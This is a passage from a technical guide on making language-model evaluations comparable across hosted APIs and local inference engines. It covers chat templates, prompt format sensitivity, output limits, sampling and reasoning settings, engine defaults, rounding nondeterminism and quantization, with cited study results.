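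Correcting the template doesn't always work the first time. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the server ignores a template in the request by default and uses the one set at launch or stored with the tokenizer. Two servers may also convert the same template differently. NVIDIA's *chat processor* page for its Dynamo serving software recommends switching to vLLM's code when Dynamo's built-in preprocessor doesn't handle a template correctly.

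### Testing what the model received

On a local run, the best test is to decode the token sequence the model received and read the text. vLLM returns the sequence if the request sets `return_token_ids`, and it has separate endpoints that render a prompt without generating a response. Reading a few prompts per model is enough to find most faults, and software can check the rest. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* verified every served prompt this way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an automatic check for multi-turn training runs that renders the conversation after every step and requires the string to match the decoded tokens exactly. The report says this is because a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade performance.

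A hosted API rarely reveals the prompt's tokens, but the prompt length it reports can help detect added ones. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can apply the published template locally, count the tokens and compare the count with the reported length. One extra token suggests a doubled start token, and an extra dozen or two suggests a default system message. The example response in OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint* documentation lists a length of 17 tokens for the four-word prompt "This is a test", an excess large enough to be a reason to look for added text.

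Closed models often have no public tokenizer, so the evaluator compares the prompt lengths that the API reports for different requests. Adding a 50-word system message should raise the reported length by at least several dozen tokens. If the length doesn't change, the endpoint has probably dropped the message. Matching lengths are weaker evidence that two prompts are the same, because two different dates can take the same number of tokens.

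| Fault | Check on the decoded local prompt | Check through a hosted API |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled start token | Count the start tokens | Reported length is one above the local count |
| Missing assistant marker | See whether the prompt ends with the marker, if the model uses one | Reported length is a few tokens short, or replies continue the question |
| Default system prompt | Search for text that is not in the saved messages | A one-word message has an unexpectedly high length |
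| Inserted date | Render with the computer's clock set to two different days and compare | Ask for today's date without supplying it |
| Reasoning switch at its default | Render with the switch on and off and compare each with the prompt sent | Look for reasoning text or a reasoning-token count |
| Ignored system message | Search for a distinctive phrase from the message | Request an unusual word in the system message and look for it in the reply |

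### Formatting the question

Even with a working template, the evaluator still has to decide how to lay out the question. Epoch AI lists how four code libraries present the same GPQA-Diamond questions:

| Library | Wording | Option labels | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer; ends with "Let's think step by step" | (A) | None | 0 for API models |
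| OpenAI simple-evals | Starts with the answer format and a request to think step by step | A) | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Starts with the question; ends by asking for a letter | (A) | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | As simple-evals, without the request to think step by step | A) | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The simple-evals library varies the system message by model. It uses a one-line message for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one for two Claude models and none for reasoning models.

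Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 answers. The differences were not statistically significant: a single run scoring 77% has a standard error of three points, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much as runs with different settings. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. That seems reasonable for GPQA-Diamond, but a test of this size could easily miss a real effect of two or three points, which is as large as the gaps between models in Hilbig's comparison.

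The order of few-shot examples can matter far more. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions and the same five examples, changing only their order. Across five orders, the model scored 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%. The lowest score came from the examples' original order, which an evaluator would be most likely to use. Verma tried only five of the 120 possible orders, on one model, so the result doesn't show how large the effect usually is. But the differences are large enough that an evaluator should always use the same order in the hosted and local runs.

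Few-shot examples can also be split into messages differently. With the chat template on, lm-evaluation-harness turns each example into a user message and an assistant reply, according to its *Chat Templates* documentation. A separate option keeps all the examples in one message. Saving the messages in advance ensures that every model gets the examples in the same format.

The characters that separate examples in a prompt can also affect scores. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the examples and the question into one user message and tried 30 punctuation marks and other non-alphanumeric characters as the separator. The gap between the best and worst separator on MMLU was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Changing the separator could put any of the three models first. Naming the separator in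 the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points, and a newline worked well without being named.

GPT-4o had an even wider range, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@". But its average over all separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The full range is useful for judging how badly a prompt can go wrong, but not for estimating the difference between two sensible prompts.

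Trailing spaces cause trouble because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. If a prompt ends with a space, the model has to continue with a word that lacks its usual leading space, a sequence it rarely saw in training. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the general problem of prompts that end partway through a token, in Chinese, languages with long compound words, and code. Leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousand times less probability than when the prompt ended at a token boundary, and larger models often did worse.

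An error like this can raise one model's score and lower another's. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares a model that reads individual bytes with one that reads tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the code at first left a space at the end of the passage and took only the first character of the answer. The byte model scored 29.3% and the token model 9.3%. With both errors corrected, they scored 23.6% and 24.0%, so the byte model's 20-point lead was an artifact. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two errors, so the space may have caused only part of that lead.

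The boundary between question and answer was also an issue in the 2023 dispute over LLaMA's MMLU scores. In the thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user estimated that a tokenization fault in the older harness lowered LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. A trailing space probably matters less in a chat prompt, where control markers follow the user's message, than where the model continues the text directly, as with a base model or a reply that the evaluator has begun. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation's example of the start of such a reply, "The answer is: ", ends in a space, so anyone who copies it should check the resulting tokens.

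The evaluator should shuffle the answer options once, save the order and update the letter of the correct answer. A model that tends to choose the first option scores higher when the correct answers happen to be listed first. Rerunning a sample of the questions with the options rotated will reveal this preference.

### When the prompt leaves something out

Some prompt differences go beyond layout. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 50 real product and policy changes. The model reads the documents that preceded each change and picks one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate.

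Khedar and colleagues first tested three open-weight checkpoints on 11 of the cases with two prompts. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B got none right with a generic prompt and eight (73%) with the prompt used in their application. With the generic prompt, models invented labels such as `delay_release`, which the scorer counted as wrong. The fine-tuned model was the most affected of the three, which they attribute to training that tied its output format closely to the application's prompt. The sample is small, but a change from zero to eight is too large to be chance. The difference mostly reflects whether the model used the right labels, and its judgment may have been no worse with the generic prompt.

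In a second test, on all 50 cases, they added a block of text that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Without definitions (%) | With definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 66 |

The open-weight model was significantly better than all three commercial models when the prompt left out the definitions, but not significantly different from any of them when the prompt included the definitions. The prompt change alone turned its 16-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5 into a 2-point deficit. All four models received the same prompt each time, so using identical prompts did not prevent the artifact. Fifty cases are too few to show that the models are equally good. Claude Opus 4.8's scores are less reliable because it helped check the correct answers.

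The prompt should be complete enough that a person who has never seen the benchmark could work out from it what counts as correct. It should define any label that could reasonably mean two things.

### What research on prompt sensitivity has found

The best-known early study is by Sclar and colleagues (2023), who varied spacing, separators and capitalization in few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, in this study, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove this sensitivity to formatting.

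Later evidence on whether better models are less sensitive to prompt format is mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts, in which no format was always best and GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5. But Su and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B was as sensitive to separators as the 8B version, and more sensitive on one benchmark, where its scores had a 40-point range against 29 for the 8B. None of these is a recent reasoning model. Epoch AI's test of one such model is encouraging, but it used only one benchmark.

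In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) ran four open-weight models on seven question-answering benchmarks with five prompt formats, including plain text, JSON and a marked answer block. For each model and benchmark, the index is the highest accuracy across the formats minus the lowest. It averaged 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 76.3 for Phi-4.

Most of the variation came from answers the extractor could not read. When the prompt asked for JSON without Markdown, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a Markdown code fence. The extractor could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Prompt length did not cause the variation, because the average index hardly changed (39.1 against 39.4 points) when Mehta kept only items whose prompts had nearly equal token counts.

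Mehta's setup probably exaggerates the differences. It limited every reply to 24 tokens, but one of the five formats asked for reasoning before the answer, and the two rarely fit in that limit. Better extraction and a higher limit might have removed much of the effect without any change to the prompt. An evaluator who sees a large prompt effect should check for parse failures and truncated replies before concluding that the model understood one wording better than another.

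### When one prompt is enough

One prompt is enough when the instructions are complete, nearly every reply from every model is readable, and the gap between models is much larger than the effect of any reasonable rewording. Running a reworded prompt on a sample of development items can test the last condition. If every model's score changes by a similar amount, the shared prompt is probably safe. A sample of 100 items will only reveal large shifts, so checking a three-point lead requires a larger one.

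A comparison needs several prompts when the models' scores are close, when the prompt includes few-shot examples, or when one model is small or fine-tuned on a particular format. A single prompt also can't support the claim that one model is better at a task in general. The evaluator should choose the prompts before seeing test scores and run every model on all of them. Mehta suggests reporting the lowest and highest accuracy alongside the mean, and *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the number of variants and the rule for combining them.

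The variants should be prompts that a careful evaluator might use. Separating the examples with a question mark would widen GPT-4o's range by tens of points, but few people would choose that separator.

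## Matching output limits, sampling and reasoning settings

Each request carries settings for how much the model may write, how the engine picks tokens and, for reasoning models, how much to reason. Using the same values for every model can treat the models unequally. At the rates for Korean given earlier, a limit of 1,000 tokens gives Solar Open room for about 4,690 bytes of text and gpt-oss only 3,450. Two versions of one model can also differ. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a user notes that the newer Claude model's tokenizer can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text. At that ratio, a limit of 1,024 tokens would hold only as much text as about 760 tokens did before.

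Reasoning creates much bigger differences, because one model may write thousands of tokens before its answer and another none.

### How the limit changes the score

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and varied only the output limit. Because reasoning mode was off, the model wrote its working in the visible reply.

| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Truncation rate (%) |
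|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model got one question right, and with 1,024 it got 1,229. Accuracy did not improve further in a second sweep that went up to 4,096 tokens. It was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers, none of them from wrong to right. The average reply grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most replies ended well before either limit. A generous limit therefore usually adds few tokens to the output.

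The truncation rate is an upper bound on the points lost to truncation, provided that a higher limit leaves the finished replies unchanged. The actual loss can be smaller because some truncated replies still score as correct. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the replies finished, yet accuracy was 51.55%, so at least 142 truncated replies scored as correct. Presumably most of them had already stated the answer. Suppose a local model trails a hosted one by three points. If 5% of the local model's replies hit the limit, truncation could explain the whole gap, but at 1% it could explain at most one point.

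Verma also ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every reply used all 256 tokens on reasoning and contained no answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, probably because the extractor sometimes found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. Verma warns against comparing this score with the 51.55% in the table, because the two runs had the same limit but very different room for an answer. The comparison could mislead readers into thinking that reasoning makes the model worse at math.

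Harder questions need far more tokens. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and dropped the hosts that could not provide that many. Hosted reasoning models also need higher limits, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises callers with a small limit to raise it.

### Finding a limit that is high enough

The evaluator can find a suitable limit for each model before the test, using development items of the same kind:

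1. Fix the model's prompt, sampling and reasoning settings, since all of them affect length.
2. Run the development items with a starting limit and record the score and the truncation rate.
3. Double the limit until almost no reply reaches it and the score rises by less than a tolerance chosen in advance.
4. Confirm the limit on development items that played no part in choosing it.
5. On the test items, report the limit, the truncation rate, and the median and a high percentile of the output lengths.

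The sample in step 4 should be fairly large. If none of 100 replies hits the limit, the true truncation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, the rate could be as high as 1%.

Once the evaluator has found a limit for each model, they can often use the largest one for all of them, so that the models have both equal limits and equal room to answer.

Sometimes no output limit is high enough to eliminate truncation. Epoch AI saw occasional "doom loops", in which a model repeats part of its response until it runs out of tokens. Reading a few truncated replies will show whether the model needs a higher limit to finish its work or is repeating itself, which is a reason to check the sampling settings.

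Stop sequences can cut replies short. These are strings that make the engine end a reply as soon as the model writes one. Harnesses use them with base models, which might otherwise answer the question and then invent another. A blank line is a common choice, but if the engine applies it to a model's reasoning, the reply ends at the first paragraph break. The Chat Completions format gives the same finish reason, `stop`, for this as for a normal ending, so the truncation rate doesn't include these replies. Chat models have their own end marker and rarely need stop sequences, so it is safest to send none to any model.

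### Settings that hosted models reject or ignore

Developers of leading reasoning models have withdrawn many of the settings that evaluators once matched. The rules below come from Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google Cloud and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Can the caller switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leave out; some values return an error | No |
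| Claude Opus 5 | Same restrictions | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Leave out | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google strongly recommends temperature 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No effect while reasoning is on | Yes |

Some of the rules are easy to break by accident. For Claude Fable 5.1, AWS allows a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both in the same request. (With top-p at 0.99, the engine samples from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%.)

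If an API ignores a temperature setting of zero instead of rejecting it, there is no error, and the log records temperature zero for a model that was sampling at its default. DeepSeek's reasoning mode accepts temperature and top-p for compatibility with existing software but ignores them. Schmalbach, in a blog post about Google's migration guide, reports the same of Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. OpenRouter ignores all three settings for Claude Opus 4.7.

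A simple way to test whether the temperature setting works is to set it to zero and ask the model 20 times for a random number between 1 and 1,000. If it gives 20 different numbers, the setting probably has no effect. One or two different answers would prove little, because temperature zero does not guarantee identical output. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B's reply to a fixed prompt changed from the 58th token onwards when the engine processed eight copies of the prompt together rather than one. Later repeats did not reproduce that change, so the test shows that such changes can happen but not how often.

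A seed fixes the random numbers that the engine uses for sampling. It can help an evaluator repeat a local run, but it doesn't make two models comparable, because the same random numbers lead to different tokens when the probabilities differ. Epoch AI notes that not every host offers a seed. Averaging several runs is a better way to reduce sampling noise, and it works for both hosted APIs and local runs.

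### Temperature zero or each developer's recommendation

Many protocols set the temperature to zero for every model. This rule is simple, removes most of the random variation between runs, and prevents the evaluator from choosing a temperature that favors a particular model. It also works well for short replies. All of Verma's runs in the table above used it, and only 0.2% of replies hit the limit when it was set to 1,024 tokens.

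A serious drawback of temperature zero is that a model can get stuck repeating itself during long reasoning. Once it has repeated a passage, another repetition can become the most likely continuation. Temperature zero always picks that continuation, while sampling can pick a different one and end the loop. If each repetition had a 5% chance of ending the loop, only about 8% of loops would last for 50 repetitions (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Google warns that temperatures below 1.0 can cause looping or worse results in Gemini 3, particularly on complex math and reasoning tasks.

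It is less clear how much this affects scores. Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss, which varied the temperature along with the prompt, were too small to settle the question.

The alternative is to run each model with the sampling settings its developer recommends. The settings then differ between models, but the same rule applies to all of them. A fair objection is that a developer could choose its recommendation with benchmarks in mind, but ordinary users get the same settings, and models like Claude Fable 5.2 don't allow any others. In a comparison that includes such a model, "temperature zero for all" would apply only to the local models. If those models are prone to loops, the rule lowers their scores without affecting the hosted model's.

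The recommended sampling settings are therefore the better default for reasoning models, with several runs per item to average out the noise. Temperature zero is still reasonable when every model accepts it and the replies are short. On a local run, the evaluator should set the recommended values explicitly, because the engine may have its own defaults.

### Matching reasoning effort

Most hosted reasoning models have an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. The labels have no common scale, and the defaults differ. Anthropic sets Claude Fable 5.2 to high by default and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a harness that omits the setting compares one model at high effort with the other at medium. A label can also change meaning between model generations. OpenAI advises developers who move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their old level and the one below it, because the newer model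 can often do as well with fewer tokens.

The effort setting can also fail to reach the model. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored the `reasoning.effort` setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. An evaluator using it to compare effort levels would have found no difference and might have concluded that extra reasoning does not help. Epoch AI ran into a similar fault with gpt-oss when OpenRouter did not pass the correct effort level to Amazon Bedrock. The model performed the same at all three levels. Running a few items at the lowest and highest levels and comparing the reasoning-token counts would catch both faults.

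Prompting a model to reason less is unreliable. Verma asked two models to keep their reasoning on GSM8K within a given number of tokens and measured how many they used on average.

| Requested maximum | Qwen3-8B used | Qwen3-30B-A3B used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

The request had some effect, since Qwen3-8B used 70% more tokens when the budget was four times as large, but 82.5% of its replies exceeded the 256-token budget. Accuracy hardly changed with the budget. Qwen3-8B scored 92.0%, 90.0% and 89.3% as the budget rose, and Verma attributes the differences to noise. GSM8K is easy for these models, so more reasoning might help on harder questions.

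Using the prompt to control reasoning can also stop working after a model upgrade. An instruction to answer without deliberating usually works on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. The effort setting is the proper control, but enforcing a maximum requires a token limit or, on a local run, an engine that forces the reasoning to end.

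Switching reasoning off everywhere would avoid these problems, but it rules out several of the strongest hosted models. Switching it off on only one route creates a new difference. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on extracting figures from financial reports in three languages. Each model used its default decoding settings and had a limit of 16,384 output tokens, including any reasoning. The researchers disabled reasoning for the API models and removed any reasoning text from the outputs before scoring, so some of the open-weight models may have reasoned while the API models could not. They acknowledge that these settings do not equalize compute. Their main finding is that models which recognize an accounting concept still miss some of its figures. This finding comes from comparing two tasks within each model, so it depends less on these settings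 than a ranking of API against open-weight models would.

### What to hold equal

When models reason for different lengths, an evaluator has to decide what "the same conditions" means. Four definitions are reasonable, and each suits a different question.

| Held equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The output limit | Which model does best if no reply may exceed this length? |
| The tokens used | Which model gets more from the same amount of writing? |
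| The cost | Which model does best for the same money? |
| Enough room to finish | How well does each model do at its chosen effort level, with no reply cut short? |

Using the same output limit for every model suits an application with a fixed limit, such as a service that must reply within a few seconds. In a test of capability, an equal limit favors models that write briefly, unless it is high enough for all the models to finish their answers.

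Evaluators cannot directly set how many tokens a model uses, but they can run each model at several effort levels, plot its score against the average tokens used, and compare the curves. Suppose model A scores 70 with 2,000 tokens per question and 78 with 8,000, while model B scores 74 with 4,000. If A gains the same amount each time its tokens double, it would also score 74 with 4,000, so its four-point lead at the higher effort level disappears when both models use the same number of tokens. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so characters are a better measure when the reasoning is visible. For hidden reasoning, the token count may be the only measure available.

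Comparing models at equal cost can give yet another result. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20, so the same output budget buys twice as many tokens from Opus. Prices also change; Fable 5.1 cost $50. For a local model, the cost per token depends on the hardware and how busy it is, so an equal-cost comparison with a hosted model is only as accurate as the assumptions behind the local figure.

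Setting output limits high enough for every model to finish is the best default for comparing capability, because it prevents truncation without forcing a model to work in an unusual way. It does not equalize the amount of reasoning. A higher score still counts if the model wrote ten times as much to get it, but readers should know that, so the report should give the effort level, average tokens and cost next to each score.

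A local machine may not have enough memory for the output length a model needs. Lowering the output limit for every model would penalize the ones that reason longest. Lowering the local model's reasoning effort may let it finish, but the comparison is then between the hosted model and what that machine can run.

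## Controlling the inference engine and the hosting provider

The same weights can get different scores even when the evaluator has matched the messages, limits and sampling settings, because the inference engine also affects the output. Its defaults may change the prompt or a setting, and its arithmetic may round differently from another engine's. The evaluator can find and correct many of these effects in a local run, but behind an API they depend on the host.

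### One checkpoint in six implementations

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the engine alone matters. They ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

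Everything else stayed the same: 16-bit weights, one type of GPU, temperature zero and one request at a time. They applied the chat template themselves so that the engines would not change the prompt. Each score is an average over twelve seeds. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest scores among the six implementations.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
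|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The largest gap, 16.60 points, is between 78.47% in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama. It was slightly larger on a different GPU and almost the same at temperature 0.7. The GPQA-Diamond gaps look large partly because the benchmark is so small that 3.54 points is seven questions. The engine also changed how often the DeepSeek model complied with adversarial prompts on JailbreakBench, by 8.9 points, so the same problem affects safety comparisons.

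The ranking of the models was much more stable. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in transformers. The exception was GPQA-Diamond in LMDeploy, where Qwen3 4B trailed the DeepSeek model by 70 correct answers to 71. In transformers, it led by 71 to 66. Pape and colleagues point out that most of their models were too far apart for a reversal to be likely.

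This stability is also less reassuring for a comparison of API and local models, because it applies to models that share an engine. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B beat the DeepSeek model 84.2% to 78.5% when both ran in transformers. If an evaluator had run Llama in Ollama and DeepSeek in vLLM, DeepSeek would have won 78.3% to 74.3%.

### Two defaults behind the largest gaps

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one feature at a time for three of the models, reran GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, and found that two defaults mattered most.

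Ollama added a second start token to prompts that already had one, even with the setting that is supposed to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This suits math poorly because the working has to reuse numbers from the question. A value of 1.0 turns the penalty off.

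| Engine and model | Correction | GSM8K before and after (%) | GSM8K gain | GPQA-Diamond gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Remove the extra start token | 74.30 → 82.64 | 8.34 | 4.55 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | Turn off the penalty | 74.30 → 75.97 | 1.67 | 2.02 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek distill | Remove the extra start token | 61.87 → 69.22 | 7.35 | 2.02 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek distill | Turn off the penalty | 61.87 → 73.54 | 11.67 | 1.52 |
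| LMDeploy, DeepSeek distill | Remove the extra start token | 73.54 → 78.24 | 4.70 | 0.00 |

Qwen3 4B, the third model, has no start token in its template, and turning off the penalty left its scores unchanged.

The study tested each correction alone, so it doesn't show what both would achieve together. For Llama in Ollama, the two GSM8K gains add up to 10.01 points, almost exactly the 9.93-point gap to transformers. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.02 points, more than its 16.60-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. For both models, the defaults could explain most of the shortfall.

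Both problems are easy to fix in a local run. The evaluator can explicitly set the repetition penalty to 1.0 and count the start tokens in the decoded prompt. Hilbig's local models also ran in Ollama, so the penalty may have applied to them. If so, it most likely lowered their scores, but probably by less than on GSM8K, because the penalty affects fewer tokens in a short label than in a long solution. Defaults change between releases, and these results are for Ollama 0.13.5 and LMDeploy 0.10.1.

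### How rounding changes the text

Engines can produce different text from the same prompt and settings because they may add the same numbers in different orders. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each addition, and the total can depend on the order.

Suppose an engine keeps three significant digits and has to choose between two next tokens, "have" and "know". The score for "have" is 12.4. The score for "know" is the sum of 12.3 and four terms of 0.04, which is exactly 12.46, so the engine should choose "know".

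- If the engine starts with the large term, 12.3 + 0.04 = 12.34, which rounds to 12.3. The same thing happens with the other three small terms. The total stays at 12.3, and the engine picks "have".
- If the engine starts with the small terms, they add up to 0.16. Then 12.3 + 0.16 = 12.46, which rounds to 12.5, and the engine picks "know".

Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two replies now continue from different sentences and may end with different answers.

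In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded two runs of the same question in which the model's more probable next word changed from "know" to "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model was running in BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Near-ties like this were common in the reasoning models they tested, and those models' long outputs also give runs many chances to diverge.

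This can happen even at temperature zero, because rounding can change which token has the highest score. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

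### Why the order of addition changes

A GPU splits a long sum into parts and works on them in parallel. The most efficient way to split it depends on the batch size, the number of requests the engine is processing together. On a hosted API, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so the same prompt can get a different reply at a busy time.

Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order to unpredictable timing among the GPU's parallel threads. Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that this is the wrong explanation for ordinary text generation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and the operations that compute a next token rarely if ever depend on which thread finishes first. Pape and colleagues' results mostly support this view. When handling one request at a time, transformers, llama.cpp,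 Ollama and SGLang each gave a model the same GSM8K score for all twelve seeds. However, vLLM's scores sometimes varied, and LMDeploy had a step that did depend on timing, so the argument doesn't apply to every engine.

A local run can give the same score every time even when a different engine would give another score. Repeating the run measures only the variation within one engine.

Several other choices change the order of addition:

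- **The number and type of GPUs.** More GPUs mean more ways to divide a sum.
- **The attention code.** Attention is the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens, and an engine may offer several programs for it.
- **Prefix caching.** The engine saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. It then processes the prompt in different pieces.

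Prefix caching is ideal for benchmarks that repeat the same few-shot examples in every prompt, and four of the five engines that Pape and colleagues tested turn it on by default. Verma found that caching cut the time per query by a factor of five to eight for 40 queries that shared a prefix of about 3,000 tokens.

### How much rounding changes the score

Replies with different text often reach the same answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K questions in vLLM, and switching the attention backend changed the text of 55% of the replies. With the same backend, fewer than 1% of the replies changed between runs. The two backends scored 90.2% and 92.6%, a difference of about six questions, which is too small to show that one is better.

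Verma's test of prefix caching is more informative because it used five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions for each of three models.

| Model | Replies with different text (%) | Change in accuracy with caching on (points) | Right answers that became wrong (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | −0.10 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3 | +0.90 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9 | 0.00 | 1.1 |

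Caching changed over a third of the replies, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. Accuracy changed by no more than it usually varies between sets of questions.

Pape and colleagues also found no consistent direction in the score changes, though some on GPQA-Diamond were larger. Turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. PyTorch, the software underneath the reference library, always breaks exact ties by picking the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picked whichever tied token its parallel search returned. When the researchers made LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from 71 to 64 and Qwen3 4B's from 70 to 69. This put Qwen3 4B ahead again, as in transformers, and removed the study's only reversal in ranking.

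The effect is greatest on small benchmarks that need long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the DeepSeek distill's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the configurations, or nearly three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. In FP32, the scores barely varied on either benchmark.

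A single run on 30 problems is too noisy to show that one model is slightly better than another. Averaging several sampled runs reduces the noise a lot. With a temperature of 0.7 and 64 runs per configuration, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 fell to 0.37 points in BF16.

An evaluator can also make a local run repeatable. Running the model in FP32 comes close, but takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU operations so that their order of addition does not depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

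Repeatability helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't make a score more accurate. A repeatable setup settles every near-tie between tokens the same way each time, and another equally valid setup might settle some of them differently. For estimating a model's ability, the extra computing time that repeatability requires is usually better used for more runs.

### Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights, so it can change the output even in the same engine. The resulting loss of quality is hard to predict. Verma compared two 16-bit models with 4-bit versions made with AWQ, a method that uses sample text to decide which weights to protect most.

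| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, change with 4-bit weights (points) | Mistral-7B, change with 4-bit weights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.70 | +4.9 |
| GSM8K | +0.61 | +2.6 |
| HumanEval | −3.04 | +3.0 |

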